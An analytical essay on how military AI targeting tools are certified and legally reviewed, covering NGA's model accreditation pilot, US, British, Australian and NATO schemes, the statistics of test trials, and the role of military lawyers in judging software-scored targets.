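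The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, sets the rules in an instruction numbered CJCSI 3505.01. GlobalSpec, which catalogues technical standards, traces it back to August 2006. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Coordinate Mensuration Certification and Program Accreditation* (2009) applied the policy to individuals, the services, the combatant commands and the Pentagon's support agencies. The Joint Staff's list of instructions includes a version from August 2022, with a second date of August 2024 beside it.

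MOS Roadmap's *0245*, an unofficial guide to one Marine Corps job, describes how Marine analysts are certified. Only certified people may do the precise measurements, and nobody can waive the requirement. Analysts complete initial training, then on-the-job training, then further training to stay proficient. A team sponsored by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the American military, certifies both the analysts and their work centres. The Department of Defense's *DoD Geospatial Intelligence (GEOINT) Accreditation and Certification* (2014) sets out accreditation for institutions that teach this kind of analysis, separately from certification for individuals.

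An examination in mensuration can be strict because each question has a right answer. An examiner can choose a point whose position surveyors have already measured on the ground and check how many metres off the analyst is. The skill also transfers between countries, since measuring a roof is much the same in any of them.

But even a fully certified analyst can measure a building's position perfectly and still have the wrong building. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, recalls the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three journalists and injured more than 20 people. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the coordinates, based partly on faulty maps, and the reviewers did not catch the error.

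### Accrediting an AI model

In August 2024 NGA began to extend accreditation from people to software with a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, told reporters that positive identification depends on good models and that a mistake might require "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation". The agency hoped the pilot would lead to common standards across the Pentagon. Federal News Network's *NGA to launch 700M data labeling competition* (2024) reports that Whitworth also saw accreditation as a way to keep the agency within the law, since its analysis often supports targeting.

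When NGA (2024) launched the pilot, it described accreditation as an evaluation of the "methodology and robustness" of a programme's procedures for developing and testing models. An accredited model therefore comes from a programme whose methods NGA has approved. This matters because careless testing produces unreliable figures. But accreditation does not show an officer how often the model mistakes lorries for rocket launchers in the town she is looking at.

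NGA had accredited two models by May 2025, according to *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025). NGA's part of Maven used one, and another intelligence agency had developed the other. NGA had also written criteria for a model card, a standard summary of what a model is for and how its developers trained and tested it. Its part of Maven had about 20,000 active users by then, so a fault in one accredited model could affect many people.

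The scheme was still running in 2026. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports that NGA opened a campaign to accredit computer-vision models, due to run until 21 July. Brett Markham, the agency's deputy director, said NGA "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build the most advanced models from scratch and asked companies to build them. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) describes a 90-day process, after which a company with an accredited model could have an advantage in winning contracts. NGA does not appear to have published the results by early October.

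Whitworth had promised that accreditation would be swift and repeatable, unlike an "onerous authority-to-operate", the permission software needs before it can run on government networks. Speed matters because units that wait too long for an approved tool may start using one that nobody has checked. But speed and commercial value both create pressure to pass models. The number of models NGA rejected, and its reasons, would be better evidence of a serious test than the number it accredited.

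NGA also created a course for people, called GEOINT Responsible AI Training (GREAT). It held pilot classes in April and May 2024 and planned to open the course to everyone who writes or uses AI software for geospatial intelligence. Developers and users study different problems, and at the end NGA asks both groups to sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly. NGA later listed GREAT and AGAIM among the responsibilities of its chief AI officer, Mark Munsell.

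A pledge records what someone intends to do, while a mensuration analyst has to produce measurements that an examiner can check. A closer equivalent for AI would be a test that gives each user a set of labelled images, some of them labelled incorrectly, and counts how many of the errors she finds.

NGA's undated page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes GREAT as a certification programme that the agency is still establishing. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, who directs NGA's operations, said in June 2026 that "every single old hire" now has to take AI training and that new recruits must already have AI skills (Edwards, 2026, *Rear Adm. Michael Baker*). It is unclear whether he meant GREAT.

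### Senior review and the allied schemes

In the senior review under Directive 3000.09, officials look for evidence that an autonomous weapon will work as intended in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The weapon should also finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or break it off or request instructions. The officials then decide whether to approve the weapon for a particular purpose. They must consider whether training and procedures are adequate, but they do not certify the crews.

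Britain relies more on continuous oversight by the organisations that buy and use AI, and has no single examination that a system must pass. The Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, covers AI from planning to disposal. Teams have to assess ethical risks and gather evidence that a system will behave reliably. The major parts of the ministry appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers to oversee this work and answer for the evidence.

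Australia described its "system of control" in a 2019 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In this system, control comes from a series of checks, from law and design through testing, training and targeting procedures to a review after use. A weapon that passes its technical tests can still fail a later check, for example if planners decide it does not suit a crowded port. But each authority may assume another has dealt with a problem. If testers expect commanders to keep a weapon out of towns, and commanders take its approval to mean that it works in towns, the weapon can be used there without ever being tested there, even if every stage goes as planned.

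NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work in early 2023 on a common certification standard for responsible AI, based on the alliance's principles, which include lawfulness, reliability and traceability. NATO hoped to finish the standard that year. By early October 2026, NATO did not appear to have publicly named any weapon or targeting system as certified under such a standard.

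| Scheme | Who decides | Main test | When they repeat it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs' instruction on coordinates | Teams sponsored by NGA | Ability to measure positions to the required standard | Analysts train continually to stay proficient | Latest listed date is August 2024, with no sign of withdrawal since |
| AGAIM | NGA | Sound methods of developing and testing a model | No published interval | Ran a campaign for companies until July |
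| GREAT | NGA | Course and signed pledge | No published interval | AI training compulsory, possibly through this course |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior Pentagon officials | Realistic tests against an adaptive enemy | Before development, before fielding and after major changes | In force, with a revision overdue |
| JSP 936 | Officials and officers within the ministry | Ethical risk and evidence of dependability | Throughout the system's life | No sign of withdrawal |
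| Australian system of control | A different authority at each stage | Law, testing, training and targeting procedures | At each stage of a weapon's life | No sign of withdrawal |
| NATO standard | NATO's board drafts it for members and industry | The alliance's principles for responsible AI | Not publicly settled | No certified weapon announced |

Under the American, British and Australian schemes for weapons, the government that wants to use a weapon also decides whether to approve it. Outside examiners would have less reason to be lenient, but few have the security clearance or knowledge of enemy countermeasures needed. The coordinate scheme partly avoids this problem because one agency's team examines analysts from other organisations on a task with measurable answers.

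### What 300 clean trials prove

If a program labels all 300 vehicles in a test correctly, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. This assumes that the trials are independent and that the chance of error is the same for each vehicle. With a 1 per cent error rate, the program's chance of labelling all 300 correctly would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. With a 0.5 per cent error rate, it would be about 22 per cent.

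By the statistical rule of three, if *n* trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence. Halving that limit requires twice as many trials without a failure.

| Error rate that testers want to rule out | Trials needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A test can still succeed after one failure, but it needs more trials: 473 instead of 299 to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Testers should also set the number of trials beforehand. If they keep testing until the result looks good, their actual confidence will be below 95 per cent.

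Whether a 1 per cent error rate is good enough depends on how often people use the system. Whitworth said that Army leaders want units to make a thousand good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. The test in the example could not rule out that 1 per cent of labels were wrong. If that were the true rate, and each decision rested on one label, ten decisions an hour would start from a wrong label.

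The 300 trials also have to resemble the fighting. If 250 took place in open desert and 50 in towns, only those 50 are direct evidence about towns, and the upper limit there is nearly 6 per cent. Three hundred frames from one video of one lorry are closer to a single trial than to 300. Even a fair sample of last month's battlefield can be misleading, because an enemy looks for the conditions in which the program fails and then creates them.

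Even with a correct error rate, an officer cannot judge how far to believe an alert without knowing how common the targets are. If software scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are rocket launchers, and mislabels 1 per cent of launchers and 1 per cent of other vehicles, it will find nearly all the launchers but also flag about 100 harmless vehicles. Roughly five alerts in six will be wrong, although the software's makers can truthfully claim 99 per cent accuracy. In a depot where half the vehicles are launchers, about 99 alerts in 100 would be right. If a certificate gave separate error rates for launchers and other vehicles, staff could work out how reliable alerts would be in their own area, provided they had some idea of how many launchers were there.

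Comparing a machine with people takes even more trials. If analysts are wrong 2 per cent of the time and the machine 1 per cent, testers would need about 2,300 trials of each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Testers can run a program on thousands of images overnight, but people take longer and get tired. The test images and the analysts' calm surroundings would also be quite unlike battle conditions.

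Simulation can provide large numbers of test runs. It works best when engineers understand the causes of failure well enough to build them into the simulator. If the simulator doesn't include wet tarpaulin, even a million simulated flights will not reveal that a sensor confuses it with metal.

### When the software or the war changes

A test result applies only to the version tested. If engineers retrain a model to recognise a new kind of launcher, its behaviour on older targets may also change, because the same internal settings produce both answers. Directive 3000.09 therefore requires regression testing after changes, which means rerunning checks to see whether anything that used to work has broken. This catches known faults that come back, but it is less good at finding new ones. If developers keep adjusting the model until it passes on the same images, those images are no longer a fair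 test. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping some images hidden from the developers.

Under the directive, a variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review only if the changes are large enough to undermine the reasons for the original approval. These may be changes to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures. The list is sensible because all but the first can change while the software stays the same. But someone has to notice the change and decide that it is substantial, and that person may be in a hurry to use the weapon.

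Maven shows that a result obtained in one theatre may not hold in another. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, reported in an April 2026 paper that Maven's computer vision had been trained mostly on imagery from America's earlier wars, particularly in Afghanistan. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, American staff tried to use it to track the movement of refugees and found it of little use. The program was working as its developers had trained it to, but they had not trained it for Ukraine's landscape. The remedy was to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

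The users noticed in this case, but a model that performs slightly worse than before is harder to catch than one that fails completely. ARI also warns that a targeting program can give wrong answers with full confidence in unfamiliar surroundings. A certificate that named the regions and seasons in the training data would at least give a newly arrived staff a reason to check.

Updates are also becoming more frequent. Whitworth described a field tool called GAMBLER that lets troops create a model for their own needs in hours or days instead of months. NGA had taken it to the 10th Mountain Division in Germany and to several other units' exercises. Soldiers who build a model to find a vehicle they saw the day before cannot put it through a 90-day accreditation first, because the enemy may have moved on by then. But if they skip accreditation, they are using a model that nobody outside the unit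 has examined.

One compromise would be to accredit the method for building models locally and limit how soldiers may use them. Soldiers might use a locally built model to point a drone's camera at a suspected launcher, but not as the only evidence for a strike. Staff could also run a new version beside the old one for a day and check every vehicle that the two classified differently. That would take much less work than a full test, though it would miss any mistake that both versions made.

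These arrangements need someone close to the fighting who knows the limits of the certificate. In 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed giving units responsible-AI officers. Such an officer could track which version of a system the unit was running, compare the area of operations with the test conditions and report failures to the developers. Britain's Responsible AI Senior Officers oversee whole organisations, which gives them more influence over policy but puts them further from a brigade that has just moved from farmland into a city.

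Under this proposal, a staff officer may have to tell a commander in the middle of a battle that the unit's best source of targets is no longer certified, and the commander will resent it. The commander may ignore an officer who can only advise, but an officer who can switch the tool off may stop a strike that would have saved lives. The officer's authority would have to be clear before the unit deployed. The post would also be worth little if brigades simply gave it to the least busy captain.

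### Certification before a contract

ARI wants Congress to move certification earlier, before the Pentagon awards a contract. Companies would have to show that an AI system met standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. They would record the results in a compulsory model card listing the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which testers had validated the system, its known failures, and the uses for which it was not certified.

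The argument for acting so early is that buyers lose much of their power after the purchase. By the time a unit receives a system, its designers have chosen the training data and decided what the operator will see, and an officer can't change either during an attack. The Patriot case supports this. Testers had found that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and the Army fielded it without correcting the problem. A card listing the fault would have warned crews, but only if the Army had passed it on.

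Early certification is difficult because a company may have only a prototype when it signs a contract, and the Pentagon often pays it to finish and test that prototype. A certificate issued then would be little evidence of how the version that reached a brigade three years later would perform. Large firms could also afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. Some of ARI's standards are also hard to turn into a pass mark. Testers can count how often a program mislabels a lorry in fog, but "explainability" might mean anything from a list of the pixels that influenced a label to an account that a tired lieutenant can use. The requirement to list unsuitable uses seems the most practical, since a company can write a first list for a prototype and the Pentagon can insist on revisions as testing continues.

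### Certification in place of control

In her Technology and Society article, Cummings proposes replacing "meaningful human control" over a weapon with "meaningful human certification" of it.

She begins by claiming that nobody agrees what meaningful control is. It could mean that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or that a person watches it until impact and can call it off. This is a fair complaint, but her own phrase has the same problem, because "certified" can mean a signed pledge, an approved method or 30,000 trials without a failure.

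Her next premise is that people make poor decisions at the moment of attack. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller in a nearby radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller speaking to the F-15 pilots did not know this. One government investigation counted 130 contributing human errors. Cummings argues that a person under such pressure, with incomplete information, has control only in name. The case is strong evidence that a last look can fail, but it cannot show how often one succeeds, because a pilot who recognises a friendly helicopter and flies on causes no crash to investigate.

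She therefore thinks people exercise the most meaningful control earlier, when they decide which targets to attack and under what conditions. For a building, a team may spend days or weeks on these decisions with lawyers present. The pilot mainly brings the bomb to the right point in the sky. The Dutch idea of a "wider loop" rests on similar reasoning and has the same weakness with targets of opportunity.

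Cummings then argues that machines already do better than pilots against fixed, well-mapped targets. A Tomahawk cruise missile can fly more than 1,000 miles and hit within metres, without tiring or fearing enemy fire. By her account, it goes wrong only when people enter the wrong data or choose the wrong target. Given the same wrong target, it would also have hit the Chinese embassy. But under the Pentagon's definitions, a missile that flies to a building its operators have selected is not an autonomous weapon. The Tomahawk's record shows that machines can be trusted to hit a chosen target, but it is much weaker evidence that they can be trusted to choose one.

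In 2019, she opposed letting machines make the decision for moving targets. She showed that an image-recognition program could identify a school bus in a normal position but fail when the bus was on its side, and overturned vehicles are not rare on a battlefield. Vision models have improved a great deal since, so her example may no longer hold. But she worried more that engineers could not predict which unfamiliar views a model would misidentify, and a higher average score does not show that they now can.

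Cummings derives two certificates from these premises. For the first, a senior person would certify that the target is legitimate and state the conditions under which it remains so. For the second, the weapon's makers and the armed service buying it would have to prove that the weapon could identify and attack such targets significantly better than people in similar circumstances, to international standards that do not exist yet. If a weapon passed, Cummings thinks armed forces would be obliged to use it. She admits that nobody knew how to run the test the second certificate requires.

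A standard of "better than people" also doesn't specify which people or which mistakes. A weapon might make fewer mistakes than a frightened pilot at night but more than a rested crew with a second drone overhead. It might make fewer mistakes in total but mistakenly attack more ambulances. Pilots tend to make different mistakes from one another, while a thousand copies of one program can all make the same mistake at once. A fair standard would need to limit the worst kinds of error as well as require a better average.

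The two certificates leave a further gap. A colonel might certify rocket launchers in a district as legitimate targets at noon, for a weapon proven to recognise launchers better than any pilot. At two o'clock the weapon correctly identifies a launcher, but it is beside a bread queue that the colonel has not seen. Cummings hopes that a future weapon could detect a child in the last seconds and steer away. Her requirement that weapons respect changing rules of engagement could cover this, but testers would then have to certify how well a machine weighs civilian lives against a launcher, and there is no agreed right answer to test it against. A simpler rule, such as breaking off whenever the weapon detects more than a few people nearby, would be easier to test but would let some launchers escape.

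Certification and human control can be compatible. Horowitz and Scharre count testing and training among the conditions of meaningful control, so a good certificate could support a person's decision without replacing it. The case for removing the final human check of the target is strongest where that check adds little, as with a missile flying to a bridge that planners have watched for a week, and weakest where the situation at the target can change after certification.

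Cummings writes that the United States indemnifies weapons makers against accidents on the battlefield. Her most practical suggestion is to end this, especially for autonomous weapons, so that the companies that vouch for a system bear some of the cost when it fails. That would give them a reason to test honestly, but also a reason to exclude so many conditions from their certificates that almost any real battle would fall outside them. A commander who used the weapon anyway would be doing so at her own risk.

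## Legal advice: how military lawyers work with automated targeting

Military lawyers advise on whether a state may lawfully field a system and whether a commander may lawfully use it against a particular building at a given time. A certificate shows how the system performed in tests, but it doesn't settle either question. The two kinds of advice usually come years apart and from different offices. Some lawyers take part in the weapons review before fielding, while engineers can still change the design. Others advise on operations, where a commander may be waiting on the phone for an answer.

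### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that has joined the protocol must review any new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Cook (2019) notes in *Taming Killer Robots* that lawyers widely consider the duty binding on every state anyway, and the American armed forces review their weapons as a matter of policy.

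Adam Cook, an Air Force lawyer, does not think autonomous weapons are illegal in themselves, but he wants reviewers to apply an extra test of human control based on time, geography and discernment. For the drone that hunts rocket launchers, these factors would presumably cover the two hours it flies alone, the ten square kilometres it searches, and how well it tells a launcher from a lorry loaded with pipes. All three depend on how a brigade uses the drone, so reviewers who approve it also accept some assumptions about its use.

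A legal review can go out of date. If reviewers approve a drone for attacking armoured vehicles in open country, and a brigade later takes an updated version into a town to hunt lorries, the review no longer covers what the brigade is doing. Unless someone sends the drone back for another review, the brigade's lawyer has to work out whether it can lawfully operate there, without the engineers or test data that the reviewers had. A system that keeps learning in the field is even harder to advise on, because its behaviour can change without an update. Freezing the model between releases would at least let lawyers know which version they were advising on.

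Software that only proposes targets may never undergo legal review if officials don't regard it as a weapon, means or method of warfare. In *The Case for AI-Based Decision Support Systems Oversight*, Liu (2024) complained that such systems lack regulatory oversight and that the law is ambiguous.

Renato Wolf's *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025) offers a way to fill part of this gap. The law already obliges those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Wolf argues that this duty covers every choice that could lead to a mistaken attack on a civilian, not only the final approval. These choices include which groups of people or objects are lawful targets, whether to use software to help sort them, what features it will look for and what score is high enough. If the target is a person, somebody must then find and recognise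 him.

Under Wolf's interpretation, a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. If a more complex model would halve a tool's errors but delay its use, the delay is easier to justify when 20% of the tool's proposals are wrong than when 1% are. If Wolf is right, lawyers have a reason to attend the meeting where engineers choose the features and the passing score, even if nobody calls the program a weapon.

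### Advice and approval

*Training Army Judge Advocates to Advise Commanders as Operational Law Attorneys* (DiMeglio, 2013) describes a call that a brigade's lawyer might get late at night. A battalion commander is watching a road by drone and sees three people digging beside it. Insurgents bury bombs this way, and have recently wounded soldiers from the brigade. But villagers also dig irrigation ditches at night, to avoid harassment by the insurgents, and civilian cars keep passing. The commander has no troops nearby to check. He is reasonably certain of what he sees and can hit the diggers with artillery, but they will probably leave within minutes. He wants to know whether the rules of engagement allow him to fire.

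Richard DiMeglio, who then headed the department that taught operational law at the Army's legal school, thinks a lawyer with only these facts could reasonably advise either way. In a real case she would know more about local habits and recent attacks. But she and the commander both know that the commander makes the decision.

A US Army lawyer's client is the Department of the Army, not the commander she advises, and she owes him candid and independent advice. She can't veto a strike, but he has reason to take her objection seriously because he may later have to explain why he ignored it. She can also take her concern to the legal office at a higher headquarters.

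When a military lawyer has no objection to a strike, she has advised only on the facts she was given. If the commander tells her he sees men burying a bomb, she can advise on attacking men who are burying a bomb. If software has labelled the men "probable emplacement team" and nobody tells her about the ditches, her advice may be legally sound and still lead to the deaths of three farmers. If the staff then record the strike as "legally reviewed", they make the label look better supported than it is.

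### How lawyers joined the targeting staff

American commanders once chose targets largely without lawyers. The geographer Craig Jones calls the Vietnam chapter of his book *The War Lawyers* "Targeting without Lawyers" (contents list in Geographical Imaginations, *The War Lawyers*). Military lawyers taught the law of war at the time, but the deputy commander in Vietnam found their training "tended to be abstract and academic", according to a later history that DiMeglio cites.

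The armed forces overhauled their law-of-war programme after Vietnam. By the time DiMeglio wrote, the Pentagon required qualified legal advisers at every level of command during planning and operations. All soldiers learned the basics of the law of war when they joined the Army, and those in units likely to deploy had further lessons every year and before they deployed. Lawyers studied operational law at the Army's school in Charlottesville, Virginia, learned from a centre that collected other lawyers' experiences, and practised with units at the Army's combat training centres.

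DiMeglio argues that lawyers must take part in planning from the start, because legal problems often go unnoticed until someone who knows the operation finds them. He also expects lawyers to understand what their unit's intelligence and targeting equipment can do. His account predates current targeting software, but by the same reasoning they would need to know how a program produced its list of targets.

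Jones is less comfortable with lawyers' closeness to targeting. According to *New Book* (2021), a summary from the research foundation ISRF, he argues that exchanges of law and policy between the United States and Israel have widened the range of targets that both treat as legitimate. In his view, lawyers restrain violence but also enable it, make it legitimate and sometimes extend it. PRIO's *Book Review* quotes him describing lawyers as an "entangled part of the targeting apparatus". Society and Space's review, *The War Lawyers*, takes his account to mean that legal procedure helps killing proceed more than it obstructs it.

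DiMeglio and Jones could both be right. A lawyer who has sat with the planners for months is better able to spot the irrigation ditch, but she is also more likely to share their wish to get the strike done. Jones relied heavily on interviews, which show how lawyers and officers understand their work but not how many strikes would have gone ahead without a lawyer. A ministry's promise that lawyers review what its targeting software proposes is little reason on its own to expect fewer or better strikes, because the effect of the review depends on what the lawyers ask.

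### Questions about one warehouse

Suppose the brigade's targeting software gives a suspected rocket store on the edge of town a score of 84 out of 100. The staff treat anything above 80 as a target worth developing. The file lists the building as a "probable munitions store", and the commander wants to strike it tonight. A lawyer who questioned the analysts might get answers like these.

| Question | Answer |
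|---|---|
| What did the software detect? | Lorries at night, guards and a new fence, but no rockets |
| Does 84 mean an 84 per cent chance? | No, it only ranks this building against others |
| How often do buildings with similar scores hold rockets? | In tests, two times in five |
| Where did the tests take place? | In another town, last winter |
| How old is the information? | The newest picture is nine days old, and the population figures are from before the war |
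| Who chose 80 as the threshold? | The staff lowered it from 90 last week because they wanted more targets |
| What has anyone checked that the software did not use? | Nothing yet |

The warehouse is a lawful target only if it has a military use, such as storing rockets. Wolf calls a fact like this a legally determinative feature. The software has no data on what is under the roof, so it relies on proxy features, which tend to accompany rockets but don't make a building a target. A soldier's uniform is also a proxy, and a very good one in a war between regular armies. Lorry traffic at night is a poor proxy for a rocket store, because a bakery has it too. Several weak proxies can add up to strong evidence, but only if they usually occur together at rocket stores and rarely do so elsewhere.

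The threshold determines how strong that case must be. Imagine that testers ran the software on 2,000 buildings, of which 40 really held rockets.

| Threshold | Buildings flagged | Rocket stores found | Harmless buildings flagged | Rocket stores missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 80 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 70 | 120 | 36 | 84 | 4 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 would flag 25 more buildings, of which ten hold rockets and fifteen are harmless. This warehouse scored 84, so it is one of those 25, and the relevant figure for it is 40 per cent. Someone defending the change could accurately tell the lawyer that 60 per cent of all buildings above 80 hold rockets, but that average is higher because it includes buildings with much higher scores.

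The lawyer also has to ask what people mean by a "false positive rate". At a threshold of 80, it could mean the 1 per cent of harmless buildings that the software wrongly flags, or the 40 per cent of flagged buildings that are harmless. Wolf uses the phrase in both senses, so a busy lawyer could easily confuse them.

Wolf accepts that a stricter threshold has a military disadvantage. In his example, 99 per cent of the people who match every feature on a list are enemy fighters, but a force that attacks only those people would miss half of the fighters. He would have the commander quantify both kinds of error, attacking the wrong people and missing fighters, and weigh them against each other. Sylvia (2025) warns that a low threshold could make a whole campaign effectively indiscriminate even if each strike hits what its planners aimed at. The threshold affects who is likely to die as much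 as many written orders do, even though an officer may be able to change it in a settings menu.

Old information causes two problems here. The enemy may have moved the rockets in the past nine days, in which case the strike would achieve nothing. Families who fled fighting elsewhere may also have moved in next door, and the pre-war population figures would leave them out of the estimate of civilian deaths. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

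The lawyer can probably help most by asking for a check that uses different evidence. Wolf distinguishes a reviewer who looks again at what the software saw from one who uses a feature the software did not have. Suppose a drone watches the loading door overnight for crews carrying long crates. It would see them at nine in ten rocket stores and at one in five other warehouses, because timber and pipes also come in long crates. Of the 25 buildings scoring between 80 and 89, the drone would see crates at nine of the ten that hold rockets and three of the fifteen that do not. Seeing crates at this warehouse would therefore raise the chance that rockets are inside from 40 per cent to 75 per cent, while seeing none would lower it to about 8 per cent.

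This calculation works only if the crates are new information. If the software had already counted them towards the score of 84, the staff would be counting the same evidence twice. The lawyer needs to ask what went into the score, even though she doesn't need to do the arithmetic.

The law does not specify how certain an attacker must be, and DiMeglio notes that there is no consensus on what level of certainty makes a targeting decision reasonable. Even at 75 per cent, the lawyer would still have to ask who lives next door, what harm the rockets could do by morning, and whether watching for another night is feasible. She might reasonably accept 75 per cent for an isolated building from which the enemy is about to fire, but object to it for a building that shares a wall with a clinic.

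### Where software enters the targeting cycle

American and NATO staffs call the whole process, from the commander's objectives to damage assessment, the joint targeting cycle. Its phases overlap and repeat, and legal questions can arise in any of them.

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), international law specialists Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo challenge the idea that decision-support software is fairly harmless because it only assists people who make the decisions. They studied reports of how Israel has used such software since October 2023, and conclude that it increasingly helps to identify, select and nominate targets, and that this could limit people's involvement in legally significant decisions or even exclude them. They also argue that cognitive bias, system errors and speed can distort oversight and accountability. They think regulators,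 armed forces and engineers have focused too much on autonomous weapons and overlooked the software that helps choose targets.

Dorsey and Bo have good reason to call decisions about who belongs to a targeted group legally significant, even if no software interprets a treaty. Wolf's apparent disagreement concerns an earlier decision. He finds no sign that Lavender helped Israel decide whether members of Hamas were lawful targets. People apparently made that legal judgement, as they would have done without the software. The judgement covers the whole group, so somebody then has to decide whether a particular man is a member. That looks like a question of fact, but a staff may have to answer it thousands of times, and each wrong answer can put a civilian on the target list.

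The dispute over Lavender is about how much these answers depended on its scores. According to *+972 Magazine*, whose disputed report Wolf uses as an illustration, Lavender rated most of Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. It reportedly used features such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones or addresses often. When someone scored above the threshold, an operator reportedly checked only that the person was male before adding him to the list. A second program, called "Where's Daddy?", then alerted operators when he got home.

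The Israeli military gives a very different account. It says that its rules do not let any technology identify targets in place of people, that an authorised intelligence officer must approve each target an analyst identifies, and that an operational commander makes the final decision after further assessments. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) compares the press reports with a statement in which the military described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack.

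A lawyer would need to know which account was true before she could advise on a strike. If a high score only prompted an analyst to start looking, the case against the man would rest on whatever the analyst found. If the *+972* account is right, the score was nearly all the evidence against him. Sylvia notes that the Israeli military has not given outsiders access to the systems, so they can't determine which account is true. Dorsey and Bo's case study has the same limitation. Their general argument depends less on Gaza, since any headquarters that asks officers to review a ranked list lets software influence which people they consider.

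Software could also take on more of the legal judgement by estimating whether civilian harm would be excessive. According to the Asser Institute's *New publication* (2023), the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock concluded that decision-support systems could not make the contextual and value-laden judgements that proportionality requires. A current model might write a persuasive paragraph on proportionality, but testers would have no agreed right answers to compare it with.

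### Software for the lawyers

The Air Force has funded a project to develop AI software for military lawyers. Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at West Point, and Alex Heit, a vice president at the Pittsburgh company VISIMO, described it to Federal News Network. The software would read target packages, which are the slide decks and images that a staff assembles for a proposed strike, and help lawyers focus on the most important information. When they spoke, the software was a proof of concept, and the team had not yet chosen the packages to train it on.

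Nasu hopes that the tool will reduce human error. Heit expects it to go further and give the lawyer a conclusion, "under the law in which we operate, this is the right step", before a person makes the decision. He suggests that another review might prevent mistakes like the bombing of a Doctors Without Borders hospital, which he attributes to an error with the coordinates. If he means the American attack in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, a better review of the slides would probably not have helped. The US military's inquiry found that the crew had the right coordinates, but their sensors pointed to an open field, so they fired on a nearby building that matched the description they had.

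Whether a lawyer can use one model to check another depends on the information the second model has. Suppose that a model proposes a hundred warehouses as targets and ten are mistakes. In four cases the file contradicts itself, perhaps because the photograph and the coordinates belong to different buildings. In the other six the file is consistent but wrong, because a timber merchant's lorries looked like an army's. A second model that reads the same files could find the first four mistakes faster than a tired lawyer. It has little chance of finding the other six, and if it reports that those files are in order, the lawyer may check them less carefully than she would have without it.

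The second model would be more useful if it could use other information, such as business records that listed the timber merchant. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool of this kind, Palantir's Target Workbench, which the Air Force uses. Its optional AI can search reports and other unstructured data for signs of civilians near a target, which staff rarely have time to do by hand. The claims about its value come from Palantir's engineers. Palantir also builds Maven, so a lawyer who used Target Workbench to check a Maven target would need to know whether the two shared data. If they did, the same error could appear in both and look like confirmation.

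The form of a program's answer also affects how a lawyer reviews it. If the program reports only "lawful", a tired lawyer can easily agree. If it reported that the newest picture was nine days old and that nobody had looked inside the clinic, she would have two things to investigate. Legal training may partly protect lawyers from automation bias, because it teaches them to look for weaknesses in a case. The West Point experiment didn't test this, since its participants were cadets and civilians.

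### Why lawyers may not ask

A lawyer can only question a score if she understands roughly how software produces one. In *Debating in Hi-Def*, the Marine Corps lawyer Evan Field (2019) criticised people on both sides of the argument about autonomous weapons, including lawyers, for repeating terms such as "neural nets" without learning how the technology works. He wanted them to find out what it means in practice for a weapon to "select and engage" a target, and he was confident that a better understanding would remove many legal objections. That understanding could just as easily raise new ones, as it does for the lawyer who learns that her warehouse belongs to the 40 per cent group.

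A military lawyer probably doesn't need to be able to program. According to *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* (2025), decision-makers need to understand intelligence when they decide whether something is a military objective, judge proportionality and choose precautions. In a short course, students could work through all three decisions using a single machine-generated file. They would have to find out what the software had measured, what it had left out and how old the data were.

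Even a well-trained lawyer may be unable to get answers. The contractor may treat its training data and error rates as commercial secrets, and an intelligence agency may not let a brigade's lawyer see where a report came from. In that case she can advise only that the staff do not know how reliable the label is, and it is worth putting that advice in writing. Ministries can do more about this than brigades, because they can make access to test results a condition of the contract.

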